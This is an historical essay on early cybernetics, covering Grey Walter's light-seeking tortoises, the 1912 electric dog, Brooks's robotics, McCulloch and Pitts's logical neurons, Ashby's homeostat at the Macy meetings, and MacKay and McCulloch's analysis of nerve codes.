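Walter had added the headlamp only to show when the steering motor was running, but it also made the tortoise react to mirrors. When a tortoise faces a mirror and the photocell picks up the headlamp's reflection, the second relay closes, which stops the steering and puts the lamp out. The reflection disappears, so the relay opens and the lamp comes on again. The cycle repeats, and the tortoise flickers and jigs in front of the glass. Two tortoises that meet face to face affect each other in a similar way.

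In 1950 Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes a slightly different version, in which such behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness" "on a purely empirical basis". That qualification limits the claim to what an observer might conclude from behaviour alone.

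The circuit fully explains the mirror behaviour, so the behaviour is not evidence that the tortoise was self-aware. The photocell registers light, but nothing in the tortoise compares that light with the state of its own lamp. If an experimenter wired up a separate lamp to go out whenever the tortoise stopped steering, the tortoise should jig in front of that too. The mirror behaviour is a good example of a feedback loop that runs through the outside world, and a good reason to be careful about inferring self-awareness from a characteristic movement.

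An exhibition text from the institute, probably by Walter, goes further and suggests that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the environment. Experiments with the tortoise can't test this interesting hypothesis about animals, because the tortoise can't perceive that the effect is its own.

There is also some doubt about what the tortoises did. Holland found a photograph of Elsie in front of a mirror, but she was carrying a candle to record her path. The candle's reflection was much brighter than the headlamp's and did not go out when the photocell faced it. The trace shows a regular approach and retreat, which looks less like a mirror dance than like Elsie being drawn to the candle's reflection and then hitting the glass. Walter's published drawing of the dance is much less regular. Holland accepts that the dance may well have happened, but he does not think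 this photograph shows it.

### Moving and rewiring

In Ashby's terms, battery charge is an obvious essential variable for a tortoise, and when the hutch worked, the tortoise regulated its charge by moving. But its wiring was fixed, except that the touch switch added the same single connection for as long as contact lasted. If someone had reversed the tortoise's response to light, so that it avoided moderately bright lamps, it would have kept avoiding them until the battery was flat.

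The homeostat could recover from that sort of reversal, but it could not seek anything out, and once stable it did nothing until something disturbed it. Walter joked that it was like a sleepy animal by the fire. The comparison suits Ashby's theory quite well, since Ashby's main example was a cat keeping warm. Half a century later, Di Paolo's simulated robots combined the two abilities by moving towards lights and changing their own connections.

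In 1950 Walter tried to add learning by designing CORA, the conditioned reflex analogue, a circuit based on Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. If someone repeatedly blew a whistle just before a flash of light, a tortoise connected to CORA would eventually approach at the sound of the whistle alone, though it needed occasional reminders to keep the habit. Boden writes that Walter connected CORA to a moving tortoise's circuits but never built it into one, and that CORA made little impression. CORA gave an existing response a new trigger, whereas Ashby's homeostat replaced a response that had stopped working.

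### The electric dog

Husbands and Holland write that the tortoises were "probably the first ever wheeled mobile autonomous robots", and that they were the first mobile robots used explicitly to study ideas about brain function. In his own paper, Holland writes that they were without doubt the first biologically inspired robots.

Any assessment of the three claims has to account for a machine from 1912. According to *1912 – Seleno, the Electric Dog*, the American inventor John Hays Hammond Jr., influenced by the biologist Jacques Loeb, sketched a light-seeking vehicle, and Benjamin Miessner built it with a mechanic, Joseph Broich. Loeb held that many animals move towards light because unequal light on their two sides produces unequal tension in their muscles.

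The electric dog was a box about three feet long on three wheels, with a light-sensitive selenium cell behind each of two large lenses. Light on either cell started the drive motor. If only one cell was lit, an electromagnet turned the steering wheel until both were lit. The dog followed a hand torch around a room at about five feet per second and stopped when the torch went out. Loeb welcomed it as support for his theory, and argued that there was no more reason to attribute sensations of light to simple animals than to the machine.

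So Walter did not build the first wheeled machine that steered itself towards a light, or the first that owed something to biology. Holland's claim is true only if "biologically inspired" means built to test a biological hypothesis. Whether the tortoises were the first autonomous robots depends on how much a machine must do for itself to count as autonomous. The dog needed a person with a torch to lead it and did nothing in the dark, while a tortoise explored without any light and could get around obstacles. That difference is a reasonable basis for saying that the tortoises were "probably" the first.

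The claim about brain function is the strongest. Miessner had already outlined a similar device for guiding a torpedo, and Loeb used the dog as evidence only after others had built it. Later light-seeking machines were entertainments, such as Philidog, which Boden mentions. It followed a torch at a Paris exhibition in 1929 and barked if the light came too near its nose. Walter, by contrast, built his machines from the start to find out what a small nervous system could do.

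In one respect, the electric dog was closer than the tortoise to the light-seeking animals Loeb studied. Loeb found that these animals, when placed before two equal lights, travel along a line midway between them. A machine with two balanced eyes, like the dog, should do the same. The tortoise had one rotating eye, which found one light before the other, so it went to that light first and might later leave it for the second. Walter called this free will, in the sense of unpredictability. One of the photographs shows Elsie visiting two candles in turn, although Holland could not identify the light that drew her through the last part of the crossing.

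### Brooks and the return of small robots

Husbands and Holland also present Walter as the pioneer of a style of research that became prominent in AI many years later, and cite the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks was reacting against extremely slow robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, which built a model of their surroundings, planned a route in it and only then moved. Brooks and others argued that a robot could do without a complete internal model if simple components, each responsible for some behaviour, responded directly to the world through a real body.

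Brooks knew about the tortoises. Jackson reports in *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human* that Brooks tried as a boy to make one from metal ice-cream tubs and scavenged electrical parts, but never got it to work. According to *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots*, he had read Walter's 1953 book *The Living Brain*. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) ranked Walter's machines with the simpler imaginary robots in Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles*. He thought bulky valves had held Walter back, as had the lack of any way to divide a whole behaviour into smaller components.

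Yet Brooks dates the new robotics to around 1984, when several researchers began to worry about how robots could cope with a changing world, and does not trace it to Walter. In *The Deep Question*, an Edge interview, he credits Ashby with an early version of the idea that brain, body and world form one system.

The closest technical resemblance also suggests rediscovery. In notes from about 1960, Walter divided the tortoise's behaviour into four patterns (exploring, approaching light, avoiding strong light and dealing with obstacles) and explained that the last overrides the two responses to light. Boden considers this equivalent to Brooks's subsumption architecture, a 1986 design in which simple behaviours run side by side and some can override others. But Brooks can't have got the scheme from the notes, because Walter never published them and Holland didn't print a long excerpt until 1996.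 He could still have learned from Walter's example that a very simple machine can do a lot.

Other researchers had less contact with Walter's work, and most of this generation discovered him as a predecessor only later. Boden writes that scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys for nearly thirty years, partly because of the publicity around them. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* says they more or less disappeared from science for a quarter of a century, until Holland's discovery in 1995 revived interest. The Bactra Review's reviewer of *Vehicles* found it odd that Braitenberg did not list *The Living Brain* among his references.

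Husbands has since become more confident. *Recent advances in evolutionary and bio-inspired adaptive robotics* (Husbands, Shim and colleagues, 2021) describes the tortoises as the very first work on truly autonomous robots, dropping the earlier "probably", and calls them "hugely influential" in later robotics and AI. The 2008 chapter's claim that Walter's style of research came first is easier to defend than the claim that it caused what followed. "Hugely influential" is hard to reconcile with decades of neglect, even allowing for Brooks's boyhood experiment.

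The 2021 review describes the Sussex group's research as motivated by Walter's approach in so far as it takes inspiration from biology. In one experiment particularly close to the tortoises, the researchers used artificial selection to design analogue circuits on a chip with a 16-by-16 array of configurable transistors, which then controlled a small wheeled robot. They first selected circuits for avoiding obstacles, then for approaching a visual target in an empty space, and finally for reaching it through clutter. Walter had chosen the connections between his two valves himself, whereas here selection determined both the connections and the properties of the individual transistors.

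## Warren McCulloch's exchanges with the British cyberneticians

In 1943, five years before Grey Walter began building a tortoise around two artificial nerve cells, the Americans Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a paper that worked out in theory what nets of simpler cells could do. McCulloch was a neurologist and psychiatrist who directed a research laboratory at the University of Illinois in Chicago and later chaired the Macy meetings. Pitts was a young logician. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* notes that people often date the birth of the field to 1943, when this paper and one by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow appeared.

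*Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) uses letters, journals and interviews to trace McCulloch's dealings with the British group. Husbands and Holland argue that ideas crossed the Atlantic in both directions and that McCulloch often helped the British indirectly, by arranging visits and collaborations.

### Nerve cells as logic

In *A logical calculus of the ideas immanent in nervous activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) began with the fact that a nerve cell either fires or does not. Each firing can therefore stand for a proposition that is true or false at a given moment. Time in the model advances in steps. A cell fires at the next step if enough of its excitatory inputs are firing now and none of its inhibitory inputs is:

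$$y(t+1) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_i x_i(t) \ge \theta \ \text{ and no inhibitory input is firing}$$

A cell with two excitatory inputs, A and B, computes "A and B" if its threshold $\theta$ is 2, and "A or B" if it is 1. If B is inhibitory instead, the cell computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts showed that logic can describe the behaviour of every net of such cells, and that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions there is a net that behaves as the expression describes. Nets with loops need a more complicated logic. A cell that excites itself, for example, keeps firing once something has set it off, so its activity shows that an input arrived but not when.

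The theory explains what a net can compute once its connections are in place, while Ashby was trying to explain how a brain comes to have useful connections.

McCulloch acknowledged his debt to Turing in 1948, saying that he had started "at entirely the wrong angle" until he saw Turing's 1936 paper, which defined an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He and Pitts thought they were "treating the brain as a Turing machine". According to Husbands and Holland, they aimed to prove the two equivalent in the last part of their 1943 paper. Strictly, the equivalence requires an unlimited tape outside the net, because a finite number of cells can only be in a finite number of states.

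Turing started work on his own binary networks in 1947, but his report on them does not mention McCulloch and Pitts. Husbands and Holland find the omission surprising, since Turing had very probably heard of the pair's work, and they leave open whether it influenced him.

### The letter about equilibrium

Ashby first wrote to McCulloch in 1946, probably enclosing his 1945 paper on adaptation. His letter seems to be lost, but McCulloch's reply of 25 November survives. McCulloch thanked him and promised to show the paper to others, including the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky, but objected that the theory "should not be phrased in terms of any sort of equilibrium". He expected the final answer to involve activity that keeps circulating along varying paths, forcing the nervous system to reorganise, until negative feedback around an "appetitive loop" stops it. Roughly, a hungry animal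 would stay active and keep changing its pathways until it had eaten.

Ashby already had an answer to part of this. In 1940 he had pointed out that a swinging pendulum is always moving and is still in stable equilibrium, so an animal can be busy while its essential variables stay within their limits. But McCulloch had a point, because calling a system stable does not explain what drives it to reorganise. *Design for a Brain* explains this with its slow loop, which triggers the change when an essential variable crosses a limit.

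Husbands and Holland note that Ashby's 1952 book explains much more clearly than his early papers how a tendency towards equilibrium can drive reorganisation, and that it makes negative feedback an explicit part of the theory. They suggest that Ashby may have taken note of McCulloch and other critics.

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of one letter and the order of events, and Ashby's journal from the period does not mention the letter. There are also other good explanations. Ashby would very likely have encountered feedback anyway, because he reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1949 and by 1952 had spent three years in a club that included control engineers.

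The suggestion also fits badly with the 2008 chapter, in which Husbands and Holland credited Ashby with the negative-feedback view of the nervous system as early as 1940. In 2012 they wrote that he did not refer explicitly to feedback mechanisms in this early work. In his 1940 equations, each variable could affect the others and so, indirectly, itself. He also knew that circular connections were important.

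Stable equilibrium is close to negative feedback but is a broader idea. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, although nothing measures its deviation or sends back a correction. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow named negative feedback in 1943 and used it to explain purposeful behaviour. Ashby therefore has priority for treating adaptation as the stability of a system with circular effects. This is still an independent British start, but a narrower one than the 2008 chapter claims.

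### September 1949

McCulloch came to London in September 1949 for an Anglo-American symposium on psychiatry at the Royal Society of Medicine. In his paper, he argued for a physiological account of neuroses. F. L. Golla, who directed the Bristol institute where Walter worked, doubted that such an account could succeed. Using the example of drinkers at pub closing time, he said that the mechanistic account might ultimately have to be matched with one's own introspection to be intelligible. He added that living beings could "objectify themselves", which no mechanical thing could ever do. McCulloch replied that he had shown that machines "can and do have ideas and purposes", so designing one with reflective knowledge of its own thinking should not be very hard.

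Many cyberneticians would have accepted the part about purposes, since they counted a machine as purposeful if negative feedback steered it to a goal, as it does a homing torpedo. But a torpedo can reach a ship without any record of how it is steering, so having a purpose in this sense does not bring a machine close to knowing its own thoughts, and McCulloch had no design for a machine that could. He also did not address the point about introspection. Even a complete description of a drinker's brain would not reveal which activity goes with feeling cheerful unless somebody asked the drinker. Golla, however, gave no reason why a machine could never examine itself.

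In another answer, McCulloch called Craik's work "brilliant" and said most of it was buried in government reports. He urged the audience to collect it and get it published soon, but the collection did not appear until 1966, as *The Nature of Psychology*. Both men had turned from philosophy to mechanisms. Craik wanted an "experimental philosophy" and McCulloch an "experimental epistemology", meaning a study of knowledge based on how the brain works. In *An asymmetric relationship* (2012), Collins asks whether McCulloch's high regard for Craik affected his own work, though Craik's book came too late to prompt the 1943 model.

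On 14 September McCulloch gave the opening talk to the Ratio Club. He chose *Finality and Form in Nervous Activity*, a popular lecture he had been giving since 1946. The audience had come for an argument, and almost everyone was disappointed. Cowan, a mathematician who later worked with McCulloch, remembered him as a "philosopher, poet, and teller of tall tales". Bates, who had by then heard him speak six times, complained that he had "chunks of his purple stuff stored parrot-wise". Ashby wrote in his journal that the club did not have much to learn from him, "though he undoubtedly has brains". Husbands and Holland think the club would have liked the symposium paper far more.

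Two days later McCulloch was in Bristol, where Ashby demonstrated the homeostat to him. Ashby thought McCulloch "was interested but gave little away", though McCulloch admitted that he had seen nothing like it in England or America. McCulloch was either more impressed than he showed or became so later. He circulated Ashby's papers and proofs among the American cyberneticians, and in 1953 he reviewed *Design for a Brain* very favourably in *Scientific American*.

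From Bristol, McCulloch went to Manchester to see Turing, who later called him "a charlatan". Nobody recorded what they discussed, so the insult can't count as Turing's judgement of the 1943 paper. Husbands and Holland guess that Turing may have disliked the showmanship that the club also disliked.

The club's members came to think better of McCulloch. He attended whenever his visits to England allowed, and in July 1953 they devoted a whole meeting to his work.

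### Randomness on trial

As chairman of the Macy meetings, McCulloch invited four Ratio Club members as guests: the psychiatrist Turner McLardy in 1950, Donald MacKay in 1951, Ashby in 1952 and Walter in 1953. Ashby had the hardest time. He gave two talks, the first on the homeostat, and faced sustained criticism from Pitts and two engineers, Jerome Wiesner and Julian Bigelow. They asked how the machine related to real animals, particularly to how animals learn. "It may be a beautiful replica of something," Bigelow said, "but heaven only knows what". Ashby nevertheless described the talk in his journal as "highly successful".

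Pitts pointed out that once Ashby had wired his random numbers into the homeostat's switches, they were a fixed sequence, so their origin made no difference. Ashby more or less agreed. He said that a regular arrangement might even be better, and that he had used random numbers almost deliberately, to show that they could work.

His second talk came from a paper called *Can a mechanical chess-player outplay its designer?* If a designer specifies everything a machine will do, the machine seemingly can't play better than the designer. Ashby's solution was to let something like Brownian movement, the random jostling of small particles, generate moves the designer had never thought of, and then select the good ones. Shortly before the trip he had summed up the idea in his journal as "Cleverness, by Selection out of Thermal Noise". He compared the process to evolution, in which random mutations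 supply the material for selection.

Bigelow interrupted almost every sentence. The conference editor, Heinz von Foerster, found this disgraceful and appealed to McCulloch, who made Bigelow save his questions for the end. Bigelow and Wiesner then made 12 of the 14 contributions to the discussion.

Wiesner objected that if you know nothing about the order of a pack of cards, it doesn't matter whether you search it systematically or at random, provided you look at each card only once. Brownian movement breaks that condition because it can produce the same move repeatedly.

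The cost is easy to work out. Someone looking for one particular card among $n$, who never looks at a card twice, needs $(n+1)/2$ looks on average and $n$ at most. Someone who puts each card back and draws again at random needs $n$ on average, and there is no maximum. For a pack of 52, the averages are 26.5 and 52. After 52 random draws, there is still a 36 per cent chance of not having found the card:

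$$\left(\frac{51}{52}\right)^{52} \approx 0.36$$

So the delay comes from forgetting, and a random order without repeats is as good as any other. To avoid repeats, a searcher has to remember what it has tried or keep its place in a fixed order. Each of the homeostat's switches kept its place by stepping through its 25 positions in turn. Wiesner's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the chess-player than to the homeostat. Repeating an attempt can also be worthwhile if the surroundings have changed, as they did whenever Ashby added or removed a glass fibre.

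Back in England, Ashby went over Bigelow's concerns in a long journal entry of 2 April 1952 and concluded that his emphasis on randomness in the chess paper "was misplaced", but the paper was already in press. The index to *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1951–52) shows that he also found a limit to the objection. When there are more than $10^{15}$ possibilities, a supposedly systematic search is random for the portion it covers. If a machine makes a million random attempts among that many possibilities, the chance that it repeats even one is about 1 in 2,000, so remembering them would save almost nothing.

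For a machine that plays chess, the number of possible positions, which is far more than $10^{15}$, matters less than whether one failure is informative about other moves. In a shuffled pack, a wrong card gives no clue to where the right one is, but in chess a blunder in one position is often a blunder in similar ones. Ashby reached a general version of this idea a year later. According to a summary in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1953), the cortex can do no better than search at random if the environment has no constraints, but it can profit from any that exist.

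Hick had doubted Ashby's reliance on chance in 1947. He gave the Ratio Club a talk on randomising devices in November 1952, and in 1953 he published his doubts in a reply to the chess paper, in the journal where it had appeared. Husbands and Holland report that Hick made exactly the same objections as the Macy group, and they treat this as confirmation that the group was right, although the card argument is convincing enough without his support.

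Hick also rejected Ashby's claim that random processes can be a source of information. A random sequence does have a high information content by Shannon's measure, because it is unpredictable, but none of that information is about chess. The machine learns which moves are good only from the results of its games, and it could learn the same from moves generated in a fixed order. Ashby was right that a machine can outplay its designer, as chess programs have done for decades, but he gave randomness too much credit.

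As a result of the trip, von Foerster invited Ashby to a professorship at Illinois in 1960, when Ashby's career in Britain was in difficulties. Ashby worked there for the rest of his career.

### How much can a nerve link carry?

McCulloch's closest scientific collaborator in the club was MacKay, a physicist he met at lunch on the day of its first meeting. He invited MacKay to spend 1951 in his Chicago laboratory. One of MacKay's tasks was to test a 1947 theory by Pitts and McCulloch that the brain recognises shapes and musical chords by scanning areas of the cortex in time with one of its electrical rhythms. The results refuted the details of the proposed mechanism. McCulloch reported this at the last Macy meeting, and was pleased that a theory of knowledge had turned out to be testable.

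The visit also led to a joint paper in 1952, in which MacKay and McCulloch compared two codes that a nerve link might use. A binary code divides time into equal slots, each of which either contains an impulse or does not. The 1943 model assumed this kind of code. An interval code carries information in the length of the gap between successive impulses.

If $T_R$ is the shortest possible gap between impulses, the binary code can carry at most $1/T_R$ bits per second. For the interval code, suppose that gaps range from $T_R$ to some maximum $T_M$, and that a receiver can distinguish gaps that differ by $\Delta T$. Each impulse then selects one of $(T_M - T_R)/\Delta T$ possibilities. If all of these are equally common, the average gap is $(T_M + T_R)/2$, and the rate is:

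$$C = \frac{2}{T_M + T_R}\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{T_M - T_R}{\Delta T}\right)$$

Allowing longer gaps increases the information in each impulse but leaves time for fewer impulses, so $T_M$ has a best value. With $T_R$ at 1 millisecond and $\Delta T$ at 0.05 milliseconds, that value is about 2 milliseconds. Each impulse then selects one of 20 gaps, which conveys 4.3 bits, and there are about 670 impulses per second.

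| Shortest gap | Timing precision | Binary code, bits per second | Interval code, bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.05 ms | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| 1 ms | 0.3 ms | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 ms | 0.05 ms | 250 | 1,090 |
| 4 ms | 0.3 ms | 250 | 620 |

The interval code carries more information in every row, even with deliberately pessimistic timing. MacKay and McCulloch also considered a more ordinary rate of 50 impulses per second, and estimated that the interval code would carry at least nine times as much as the binary code. That estimate is too high because it counts only one bit per impulse for the binary code, and empty slots carry information too. With 4-millisecond slots and an impulse in every fifth slot on average, the binary code could carry about 180 bits per second. The interval code could carry just under 500, a little over two and a half times as much.

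They concluded only that efficiency gives no reason to think the brain uses a binary code, not that it uses an interval code. They thought it much more likely that nervous activity depends on the presence, timing and even the size of impulses together. They also suspected that the right concepts, once found, might have as little to do with single neurons as temperature has with single gas molecules.

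This was a considerable concession from McCulloch, whose best-known work treated neurons as binary elements, though the 1943 proofs about what nets of such neurons can compute do not depend on efficiency. In *Factors Limiting the Maximum Impulse Transmitting Ability of an Afferent System*, McCulloch, Wall, Lettvin and colleagues later made the further criticism that earlier estimates of capacity had assumed 800 to 1,000 impulses per second, which nerves almost never reach in nature. That counts against the first two rows of the table more than the last two. Husbands and Holland write that later findings supported the idea of several codes working in different contexts or types of neuron. The question is still open. Végh and Berki's *Revisiting neural information, computing and linking capacity* (2023) describes "fierce debates" about how neurons represent and process information.

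MacKay's year in Chicago, spent among physiologists, also turned him towards the brain. He had come with his own theory of information, which was meant to include meaning by representing it as a direction in a space of features, and McCulloch thought it suited biology better than Shannon's. But MacKay left most of his remaining ideas in pure information theory "to grow cold". He was a strict Calvinist and had to look away from the naked swimmers in the pond at McCulloch's farm, but the two men stayed close until McCulloch's death in 1969.

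### Friends and younger visitors

Walter and McCulloch met in 1946 and wrote to each other regularly from 1947 to 1960. Both were showmen. When McCulloch invited Walter to the last Macy meeting, Walter asked whether he should come as a physiologist, a model maker, an engineer "or just my usual universal ham act". They never collaborated on research, and Husbands and Holland say only that it is hard to imagine the two men had no general influence on each other.

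McCulloch's help to younger people is much easier to document. Alex Andrew was a doctoral student in Glasgow when he met McCulloch, who was lecturing there. Andrew accepted an invitation to MIT, where McCulloch was by then working, and spent 1954 and half of 1955 there studying frog vision under Jerome Lettvin and Patrick Wall. His results helped lead to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), a landmark paper by Lettvin, McCulloch, Pitts and Humberto Maturana, which acknowledges his work. Barlow, of the Ratio Club, had suggested in 1953 that some cells in the frog's retina detect flies.

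Jack Cowan went to MIT from Imperial College London in 1958, found that he did not quite fit his first research group, and asked to join McCulloch's in 1960. There his focus moved from abstract automata towards the nervous system, and he later did important work on neural networks. In 1967 he took over the chair of the mathematical biology committee at the University of Chicago from Rashevsky, to whom McCulloch had promised in 1946 to show Ashby's paper.
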